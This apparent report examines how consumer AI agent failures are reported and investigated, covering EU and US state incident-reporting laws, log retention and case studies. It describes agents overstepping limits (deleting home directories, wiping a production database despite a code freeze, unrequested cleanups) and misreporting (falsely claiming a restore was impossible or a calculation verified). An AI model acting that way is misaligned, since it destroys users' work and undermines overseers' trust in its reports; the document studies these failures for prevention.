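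Article 55 of the same act matters more for consumer agents. It applies to providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, in practice the most powerful models, including those behind the best-known agents. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

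The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model does not have to report under either law.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is the report public? | Status in December 2026 |
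|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both the model and the system | No duty to publish | Applies, but the main high-risk rules don't yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, but anonymised totals every year from 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
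| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but anonymised totals every year from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It is unclear how much Article 73 can achieve in the meantime. The postponed requirements include keeping logs for at least six months, but don't specify that the logs must record an agent's tool calls.

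New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. Developers have been able to register with the state since 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting. These laws could be short-lived, since the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

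The White House's October 2026 order to report incidents is harder to classify. Its AI task force called reporting an obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A few days later, the task force asked a senior defence official to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It seems unlikely that anyone involved was considering everyday consumer failures, such as mistakes with groceries.

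### Three everyday failures

The EU definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

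California and New York use almost identical definitions of a *critical safety incident*:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control
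- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Here is how three familiar failures would fare:

| Failure | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted $31 purchase | No | No |
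| Wiped home directory | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No |
| Leaked home address | Possibly, as a breach of data protection law | No, unless someone is injured |

The purchase is the easiest case because $31 is clearly not serious harm to property. It would take nearly 32 million purchases like Fowler's to reach $1 billion, and they would also have to count as a single incident and involve something like theft or a model evading control.

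It is less clear whether the wiped directory would have to be reported in the EU. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists unexpected behaviour as a possible malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton, so an unrequested deletion might well qualify. It is harder to tell whether losing personal files is serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. Permanently losing years of work might be serious enough, but losing a folder that the user restored from a backup the same day probably wouldn't be. In California and New York, property includes intangible property, so files may count, but the loss of a home directory would not reach the $1 billion threshold.

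The leaked address could qualify in the EU, where the protection of personal data is a fundamental right and the item on fundamental rights doesn't require a breach to be serious. If Robb had lived there, whether there was a breach might have depended on whether he had authorised Muse to share his address, which the coverage never made clear. Neither state's definition mentions privacy. But if the buyer had attacked and injured Robb on his doorstep, that could have qualified under the item on loss of control, which sets no minimum number of victims. Meta would then have had to decide whether Muse had been out of control, a term that neither law defines.

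The state definitions also exclude failures that sound much worse than these. OpenClaw ignored Yue's commands to stop deleting her emails, but that does not count because nobody was hurt. An agent that forges its user's approval is excluded because it deceives the user, and the last item covers only deception of the developer. California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

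### Why the thresholds are so high

California's legislators wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies, and they chose an emergency agency to receive the reports. A California Assembly analysis describes the purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul objected to New York's original bill because it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. New York's rewritten law closely follows California's wording.

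Workload is another reason. Both state offices must review every developer's report, whereas NASA's staff could fully process only a fifth of the aviation reports they received. The public can also report critical safety incidents, but the offices may choose whether to review those reports. A user whose agent wiped a laptop could fill in the form, but nothing on it would fit that incident.

Because the threshold is so high, the states miss most of the early warning that incident reports could provide. Deception of the developer is the only item in the state definitions that doesn't require harm. The authorities learn of everything else only after someone has been injured or a catastrophe has happened. A year without reports would therefore show very little about how agents behave in ordinary use.

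Other developers might learn little even from the incidents that are reported. On the state forms, developers report the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether they were using the model internally. They don't have to report the agent's permissions, its commands or whether there was a checkpoint, so the reports can lack much of the information that Wang and colleagues found missing from public databases. The reports are also exempt from public records laws, and the yearly totals must be anonymous. There are so few frontier developers that the offices may have to keep those totals vague to avoid identifying anyone.

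In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Changing the definition of an incident may take new legislation, since SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what counts as an incident. New York has more flexibility because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve the law's purpose and must include any recommended changes to the law in its yearly report.

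### A lighter tier for smaller failures

GovAI's brief recommends requiring developers to report harm and near misses, including any during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons with the industry. In return, the brief proposes trying out *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.

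Others would keep some of the reporting voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how compulsory reporting above a threshold can work alongside voluntary reporting. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. An opinion article in Independent Australia suggests a public register of near misses, whose keepers would publish recurring lessons and alert regulators to patterns across industries.

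A lighter tier could also require totals instead of reports on individual cases. For example, each quarter a developer would publish the number of tasks its agent carried out and the number of unwanted deletions the developer confirmed. Anyone could then calculate a failure rate, which isn't possible with incident databases because they lack the total number of tasks.

The main objections to a lighter tier are cost, noise and the behaviour of lawyers. For agents, there is no natural lower limit on what counts as a near miss. A user who refuses an agent's request to delete something important has intervened to prevent harm, so the refusal arguably qualifies. If 35 million people each did this once a month, developers would owe 35 million reports a month. Somebody would have to sort them and could easily miss a serious case. A narrower definition would help, but the complaints about the EU's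 vague terms suggest that one is hard to write.

A near-miss report also creates legal risk, because it proves that the company knew about a fault before the fault hurt anyone. Lawyers for future victims could use it as evidence, so the company's own lawyers have a strong reason to make it as vague as possible. Berman and Oberfield (2025) point out in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that developers can already hedge their reports under New York's law by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't by itself stop anyone from using the reported facts in court. A safe harbour would offer more protection, but like an aviation-style waiver, it would need limits to prevent abuse.

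Publishing totals in a few fixed categories avoids many of these problems. Nobody has to write up each case, lawyers have less to hedge, and no user's files are exposed. But a developer with poor monitoring would confirm fewer deletions and look safer than a careful rival, so someone outside the company would have to check how it counts. Totals also don't show why an agent failed. For everyday failures, requiring totals and keeping reports of individual near misses voluntary would probably work better than requiring developers to report every near miss.

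### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law can apply to failures far too small to meet the thresholds in the AI laws. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) notes that the US agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include the way a company charges for its services. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. An agent that made unwanted $31 purchases for thousands of customers could therefore interest the FTC, even though the failure would fall far short of a critical safety incident.

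Advertising can matter as much as the failure itself. If a company promised that its agent always asked before paying, and its own tests showed otherwise, the promise might be deceptive. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under similar state laws in October 2026, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

The subpoenas that the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI that month are *civil investigative demands*, which an agency uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. A company writing a voluntary report chooses which failures to describe and how, but a demand can cover failures that the company would rather not mention, along with the emails and test results that show what its staff knew at the time. Because the FTC also asked for marketing material and privacy policies, it can compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.

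The FTC can also question people. Axios reported later in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Curi reported plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. The FTC could use such a probe to obtain complaint counts and usage figures, and from these calculate a failure rate for an everyday fault. There is no public evidence that it requested these figures in its subpoenas. The government's recent measures against AI companies followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so everyday faults such as deleted folders may not be a priority.

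An FTC investigation is a poor substitute for regular reporting. It covers only the companies and period the agency selects, and it can take years. The FTC generally has to keep the documents it obtains confidential, so users and other developers may learn about a fault only if the agency sues, settles or publishes its findings.

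## How an agent failure is investigated

Complaints, databases and official reports can show that an agent deleted someone's files. To prevent another deletion, investigators also need to know why the first one happened, and a single deletion can have several causes that need different fixes.

### A way out of the test copy

The Reddit user who lost about 48,000 files in September 2026 had taken a sensible precaution by authorising Claude Code to work only on isolated copies of the software. But the copies reportedly contained *junctions*, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. Programmers use them to avoid duplicating large folders. Some deletion commands remove only the link, while others follow it and delete the files in the original folder.

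According to the anonymous commentary *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026), the agent treated removing the test environment as a simple walk through its folders. The sub-agent apparently followed the junctions into the live project and deleted its contents in under two minutes.

Even if this unverified account is accurate, it leaves several explanations open. The model may not have checked for links. The main agent may have told the sub-agent that everything in the copy was disposable. Whoever made the copy may have used junctions without mentioning them. Claude Code also let a command aimed at the copy delete files outside it. All four could be true at once, and changing any one might have prevented the loss.

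### Causes inside and outside the model

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for sorting out such explanations. They adapted it from methods that accident investigators use in aviation, which trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. For agents, they distinguish three groups of causes:

- *System factors* are the same every time people use the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, its system prompt, and its *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools.
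- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, a tool may be broken or have more access than the task needs, and information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker.
- *Cognitive errors* are what the agent got wrong on the way to the damage. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand what it noticed, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly.

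System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws observable in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

The Reddit user would see the same result from any of the four kinds of cognitive error. The sub-agent may not have seen the junctions because it never listed the folder's contents. It may have seen them and mistaken them for ordinary folders. It may have recognised them and decided that deleting them was safe. Or it may have meant to remove only the links and typed the wrong option. A tool that displayed every link before a deletion would help with the first error but not the last.

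The relevant context can be as ordinary as the wording of a request. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user who lost a small folder outside a project suspected that their own prompt was the cause. They had asked Codex, which had full access to the computer, to clean up "generated/source-control junk" and deal with leftover files. A person would probably have assumed that the request covered only the project, but the user apparently did not specify this in the prompt.

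Some causes fit more than one group. For example, the goal that a developer rewards in training is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a cause in the group that best helps to identify a fix.

Even a developer with complete access may not be able to determine why a failure happened. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem.

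### What investigators need to see

Each group of causes leaves different traces. The user's prompt helps to identify contextual factors, and the system prompt helps with system factors. A record of the model's actions bears on all three groups. Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into three types, and separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep in case investigators ask for it:

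| Evidence | What a report should contain | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings such as the random seed | Documentation of training, tests and safeguards, plus a log of what changed in each version |
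| Information about tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and login requirements, and what it collects about the user | Every attempted action, result and error, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

In the case of Fowler's eggs, the tool's state would include the contents of the Instacart basket. Investigators might also need secure access to the same version of the agent to rerun the task.

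The exact model version matters because a user may not know which model was running. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss that occurred after Anthropic's safety software had automatically switched the developer to an older model, Opus 4.8. A report that named only the model the developer had selected would have led investigators to examine the wrong model.

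Some complaints already include details about the system. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report on Codex's GitHub page, the user lasertiger lists the Codex version, the model and its effort setting, the subscription type and the operating system. Those few lines contain more information about the system than most entries in the public databases.

When an agent runs on a personal computer, the user holds some of the evidence, such as the permissions they granted and the software they had installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer this information, as developers of other software do after a crash. But an agent that deletes files can also delete evidence. Codex normally keeps its session records in a hidden folder inside the user's home directory, so if it wipes that directory, it may also wipe the record of how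 it did so.

Pustozerova and colleagues extended the list in September 2026, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. They were mainly interested in attacks on agents, but they note that their description of the agent could also serve for incidents that an agent caused itself. Their additions include:

- everything the agent read from or wrote to its stored memory
- the autonomy its design allowed, and the autonomy it actually had when the incident happened
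- the tools it could have used, and the ones it did use
- the chain of delegation from the original request to the last sub-agent
- whose identity and permissions it used for each action
- which sources and components it was supposed to trust
- which other agents took part, and the messages between them

The messages between agents could resolve one of the main uncertainties in the Reddit case. They would show whether the main agent wrongly told the sub-agent that the copy contained no links, or warned it about them and the sub-agent made the error itself. A log that recorded both agents as "Claude Code" would not distinguish these cases.

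It is equally useful to distinguish what an agent was allowed to do on its own from what it actually did on its own. Two agents may both be allowed to delete any file on a computer, but one may have asked before each deletion while the other never did.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want logs to be tamper-resistant, because a compromised agent could alter its own record. Even an uncompromised agent with full access to a computer could easily delete old session files as clutter if it were told to tidy up.

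### How long to keep a log

The longer a company keeps an agent's complete log, the more private material a thief could steal or a court could demand. But if the company deletes it too soon, nobody can investigate a failure that the user discovers late.

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers *zero data retention*, under which they normally stored nothing. This protects privacy well but leaves investigators little to examine.

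A log kept for thirty days would be long enough for a law professor who comes back from lunch to find his syllabus missing, but not for someone who finds out at tax time that an agent deleted last summer's receipts. The six-month minimum in the EU's rules for high-risk systems would help more, although those rules don't cover most consumer agents. Even six months can be too short, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, because an attacker may compromise an agent gradually and the log may expire before anyone recognises the attack.

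Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs further investigation. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as letting an agent make purchases from a user's accounts. A default period limits how much private data companies store, but they can extend it only if someone notices the failure before the period ends.

Another compromise would be to keep commands longer than the contents of files and messages. A list of the 48,218 deleted files, at about 100 characters per name and location, would be less than 5 megabytes. It would show what the agent deleted without revealing what was in the files. File names can be revealing too, so the safest place for the list may be the user's own computer, in a folder the agent can't change. The list would be less useful for establishing why the agent deleted the files, because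 it wouldn't show what the agent had read beforehand.

A log can also be kept without being published. For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues favour broad categories over free text, with enough reports in each category that none can be traced to a particular person or company. This would remove details that engineers need, as hiding a developer's identity does. Giving accredited investigators the details while the public sees only the categories would reduce this conflict between privacy and usefulness, but outsiders would find it harder to check the investigators' work.

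### What an apology can't explain

After the Reddit user's files disappeared, the agent reportedly said, "I broke something." This was a useful warning to check for damage, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

A language model has no separate record of the calculations that produced an earlier command, so when someone asks why it issued that command, it can only write an answer based on the conversation so far. If an agent writes "I deleted the wrong folder because I was careless," investigators can use a log to check what it deleted, but usually not why.

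A failure on 4 August 2026 shows how misleading an agent's stated motive could be. In *Data as Code*, Vaughan (2026) reports that a Windows user asked Codex to audit files from its previous sessions. One file contained Codex's safety instructions, which included a destructive command, presumably as an example of what not to do. Bash, the program that carries out typed commands, treated the text as code and ran it, deleting the user's home directory. On this account, the model never chose to delete anything, so any motive it gave if asked would have been false.

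Agents can also give false accounts of work that caused no obvious damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model that updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation. When the user challenged this, the script proved better evidence than the draft, since it contained the known answer and showed that the calculation had never produced it.

A good log can show which command ran, in which folder, at what time, with whose permission and after which warnings. If it shows no deletion of the missing folder, that suggests another cause, such as a syncing program. But the agent could still be responsible, because it may have started a script that deleted the folder, and the log may contain only the script's name.

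The model's chain of thought is the closest thing to a record of its reasons. It is usually better evidence than an apology because the model wrote it before the damage, though it can still be misleading. Investigators can test a suspected cause more directly by rerunning the task many times, with and without it. For example, they could run the same model on hundreds of disposable copies containing junctions, and warn it about the junctions in only half of the runs. If the warned runs deleted far fewer outside files, missing information probably contributed to the failure.

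### Three losses in one week

The best-documented consumer case so far concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship model in July 2026. In the system card of 9 July, OpenAI warned that Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, but said the absolute rate remained low.

OpenAI attributed such behaviour mainly to eagerness to finish the task and to a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted files on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model when coding with it, especially on long tasks.

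An investigator would also want to examine a change mentioned in the system card. OpenAI had given earlier models cautious instructions to stop them overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, aiming for more autonomy without the extra caution. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two did equally well on a measure that also required completing the task. The change may have contributed to what followed, though no published evidence establishes that it did.

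Within days, developers were reporting losses on X. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes three of them:

| User | What was lost | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer | Almost all the files on his Mac | In full-access mode, the agent ran a command that deletes files permanently |
| Bruno Lemos | Data in a live production database | The agent ran tests that clear the database's tables |
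| Joey Kudish | Files in his home directory, which he restored from backups | After finishing the task, the agent began a cleanup he hadn't requested and gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete location |

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines the file and database losses into one incident. An investigator has to separate them because a repair for one may not fix another.

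### How $HOME became dangerous

On a Mac or Linux computer, each user has a *home directory*, the folder that contains their documents, desktop, downloads and most of their settings. For a Mac user called Anna, this is normally /Users/anna. Programs find the folder through HOME, an *environment variable*, which is a named value that the system passes to them. In a command, $HOME means "whichever folder HOME currently refers to".

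Programs often write settings and temporary files to the home directory. To keep a test from cluttering or damaging the real one, a programmer can make HOME refer to a temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. But the change applies only within the command session where the programmer made it. If an agent opens a new session before it cleans up, the following can happen:

| Step | Command | Folder that $HOME refers to |
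|---|---|---|
| Redirect HOME for a test | `export HOME=/tmp/test` | /tmp/test |
| Start a new session | (none) | /Users/anna |
| Delete the "temporary" folder | `rm -rf "$HOME"` | /Users/anna |

The last command would have been correct in the first session, but in the second it deletes Anna's own files without prompting for confirmation or moving them to the Trash.

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, described a similar error in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. He said these happened most often when Codex had full access and was running with neither a sandbox nor *auto-review*, in which a second AI agent checks risky actions. The model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory, made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory. The statement doesn't give the exact commands, so the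 sequence may have differed from the one in Anna's case.

Small errors in retelling can obscure how a failure happened. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says at one point that the model accidentally cleared the $HOME variable. In fact, the model deleted the folder that the variable referred to. Clearing the variable would only have left programs without the folder's location.

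The phrase "honest mistake" also deserves some caution, because it makes a claim about motive. A log could show that Sol meant to use a temporary folder, since it would contain the command that redirected HOME, and that would count against the idea that Sol set out to destroy the user's files. But Sol also had a documented tendency to assume permission it didn't have, and a model can make a technical slip while doing a cleanup that nobody requested.

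Techzine attributes Shumer's loss to the $HOME error, which seems plausible, but that error doesn't explain what happened to Lemos. In his screenshot, the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty a database so that each test starts from a known state. This is harmless on a practice database, but the agent apparently ran them on the live one, which would have been just as damaging even if $HOME had never changed.

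Kudish's case is harder to classify. The deleted files were in his home directory, but he blamed a location that one agent passed to another. A bad value of $HOME could have produced that location, or the main agent could have left part of it out. The messages between the two agents would probably show which happened.

### Repairs in July and August

Sottiaux promised changes to the instructions Codex gives the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes and extra safeguards in the software around the model. He also promised a detailed post-mortem and said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). He gave no figures for deletions or tasks.

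Two second-hand summaries describe the later repairs. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's briefing of 20 August based on reporting by the news site The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI removed a way full access could be turned on unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned digest, lists instructions not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions and additional safety training. The two lists are compatible, but a statement from OpenAI detailing each change would be more reliable than either.

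If these summaries are right, the repairs would have affected the July losses very differently:

| Repair | Deletion caused by the $HOME error | Loss of Lemos's database |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to reuse $HOME | Makes the error less likely | No effect |
| Check the target of deletion commands | Should block the deletion | Probably no effect, since the tests emptied tables rather than folders |
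| Stop full access from coming on by accident | Helps users who hadn't chosen it | Helps only if he hadn't chosen it and the sandbox would have blocked the tests |
| Steer users towards the sandbox | Should block the deletion | Could help if the sandbox cut the connection to the database |
| Train the model against destructive actions | May help | May help |

The first and last repairs depend on the model behaving differently, so they can only make a deletion less likely. A check on the target works even when the model makes a mistake, as long as the check recognises the command, but it might miss a script that deletes files in an unusual way. A sandbox covers more cases because the operating system blocks any change outside the permitted folders, whatever the command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces such limits on Macs, Linux and Windows.

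To test whether the $HOME repair worked, OpenAI would need to count deletions of home directories per million tasks before and after the change, and check the logs for the same mechanism. Without the log check, a case like the one on 4 August, when Bash ran Codex's safety instructions, could look like a return of the old fault. Later complaints alone don't show that the repairs failed. The later GitHub report by lasertiger alleges that GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, did more than $10,000 of damage after the user told it to reboot a server, but this is a single unverified complaint about a different task.

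### Who was to blame?

The $HOME deletions had three causes: the model issued a bad command, the product ran it, and Codex was in a mode that gave the command full access. A correct command would have done no harm even with full access, and a sandbox would have blocked the bad one. A check on the target could have stopped the deletion in either mode. Because removing any one of these causes could have prevented the loss, it makes little sense to say that the model caused, for example, 60% of it.

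Codex's default settings were fairly safe. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex on a personal computer starts with no network access and can write only inside the active project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex asks for approval before editing files elsewhere. So the $HOME deletions mostly happened after someone or something had turned these protections off.

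The users could be held responsible for the deletions. Shumer acknowledged that he was using full access, and Kudish's backups show that a wiped home directory need not be a disaster. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the sandbox was never optional and that the deletions "should have surprised nobody". Before the complaints appeared, OpenAI had published advice to supervise the model. Developers, unlike most consumers, could be expected to understand what full access to a computer meant.

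The same warning also supports the case against OpenAI. The company knew that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions, yet released it with a mode in which one such action could erase a computer. The warning was a sentence in a long technical document, which does little to protect people who will never open it. OpenAI also knew why users turned the protections off, since *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) had reported in April that frequent approval requests frustrated users, who then switched to full access. Users who let an agent change any file have not asked it to delete them all. According to Techzine, Sottiaux himself said the behaviour was undesirable even when a user had deliberately switched off the protections.

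A similar argument followed the loss of the 48,000 files. Some Reddit users dismissed it as a "skill issue" and told the victim to keep a remote copy of the project. claudenews agreed about the copy but pointed out that many developers wouldn't think of junctions until one had caused them a problem. It called for Claude Code to refuse to touch folders that lead outside the expected workspace unless the user explicitly allows it.

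There is a stronger case for changing the product than for advising users if the aim is to prevent further losses. Users can't predict every odd combination of links, variables and commands, but a developer can add one check that protects every user. Backups are still worth keeping because no check will catch everything, but advice about them reaches users one at a time, and many will hear it only after they have lost something.

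Blame for the individual losses depends partly on whether each user chose full access, which outsiders don't know. If the mode could be turned on unintentionally, as Renascence reports, some victims may never have chosen it. OpenAI's records might show, for each deletion, whether the user had selected the mode, what warning appeared and when. Users would bear some responsibility if they had dismissed a clear warning that morning, but almost none if their settings had changed without their knowledge.

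## How developers choose which failures to work on

After an investigation, a developer may know what to repair but rarely has the staff to repair everything at once. Some developers may work first on the failures that someone described vividly, which is called *anecdote-driven prioritisation*. Few teams would adopt this as a policy, but it can happen by default if a complaint spreads and the chief executive asks about it. Developers can instead rank failures by how often they happen and how much harm they do, but they may not have the numbers to do so.

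### What one good story can do

A single well-documented case, such as a user's report with a complete log, proves that a failure is possible. Tests often miss rare failures. If an agent wipes a home directory once in every million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 3 million tasks for a 95% chance.

Stories also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. A developer that has never considered Windows junctions won't have a test or a complaint category for them. Medicine has the same problem, because drug trials are too small and too short to catch every harmful reaction. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) argues that analysing voluntary reports is irreplaceable for quickly detecting rare and unpredictable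 drug reactions.

Finally, individual reports are available sooner than reliable statistics. OpenAI needed only a few reports to find the $HOME error. To get a reliable rate from complaints, it would have had to wait for more people to lose their files.

### Fame, novelty and a good screenshot

How vivid a failure is has little to do with how much harm it does across all users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news-based records to favour cases that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or involve large and measurable harm. Engineers who learn about failures from the news get the same selection. An agent deleting a database is news the first time but not the hundredth, even if the fault has become more common.

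Well-known users also get heard more easily, and a company has a selfish reason to help them first. A widely publicized complaint drives customers away whether or not the fault is common, so fixing that fault may be best for the company even when other faults do its users more harm.

### Replit and the deleted database

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

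The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he managed to do so anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. His posts on X drew a quick response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion "unacceptable" and said staff had worked over the weekend on a fix. SaaStr's account connects the changes to particular faults:

| Fault | Replit's change | What the change left open |
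|---|---|---|
| The app used one database for both testing and live data | Separate databases, with the agent limited to the test one by default | Changes can still reach the live database when the user publishes the app |
| The agent wrongly said that a restore was impossible | Access to Replit's documentation for the agent, and better restore tools | The agent can still misread or ignore the documentation |
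| The agent ignored the code freeze | A mode for planning only, in which the agent can't edit anything | Users still had no way to enforce a freeze outside that mode |

Separating the databases was a good repair because it protects every user and doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. It is less clear how much Lemkin had to do with it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the posts about the incident forced an update to the agent. But Plushcap (2025), a website that summarises companies' blog posts, lists separate databases among the features in a Replit announcement from 15 May, two months before the deletion. Replit's own list of changes for that week (Replit, 2025) doesn't mention them. Most likely, Replit had planned the separation but hadn't finished it, and the publicity made it a higher priority. Replit (2025) announced easier changes soon afterwards, on 1 August. The agent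 could now read its documentation, and a redesigned screen made it easier to tell the two kinds of database apart.

The loss was smaller than the headlines suggested. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data were real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack, a technology news site, was more sceptical, noting that Lemkin never posted his full prompts and that Replit's beginner's guide already explained how to restore a database.

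These are fair criticisms of the story, but they don't weaken the case for the repair. Any Replit app that kept its test and live data in one database was exposed to the same mistake, including apps whose owners had much more to lose. The anecdote was useful because it revealed a fault in the product's design, which engineers could confirm without knowing exactly what Lemkin had typed. Outsiders can't judge whether it was also the most harmful fault on Replit's list, because the company didn't publish how many other users had lost data.

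The separation is also incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the test database, and publishing the app applies any changes to that database's structure to the live one. If the agent deleted a table from the test database and the user didn't notice, publishing could presumably delete the live table too.

### When good numbers outweighed unease

Three months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to numbers than to other evidence when it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a fault known as *sycophancy*. The case involved a chatbot rather than an agent, and the model is now long out of date, but few companies have described such a decision so openly.

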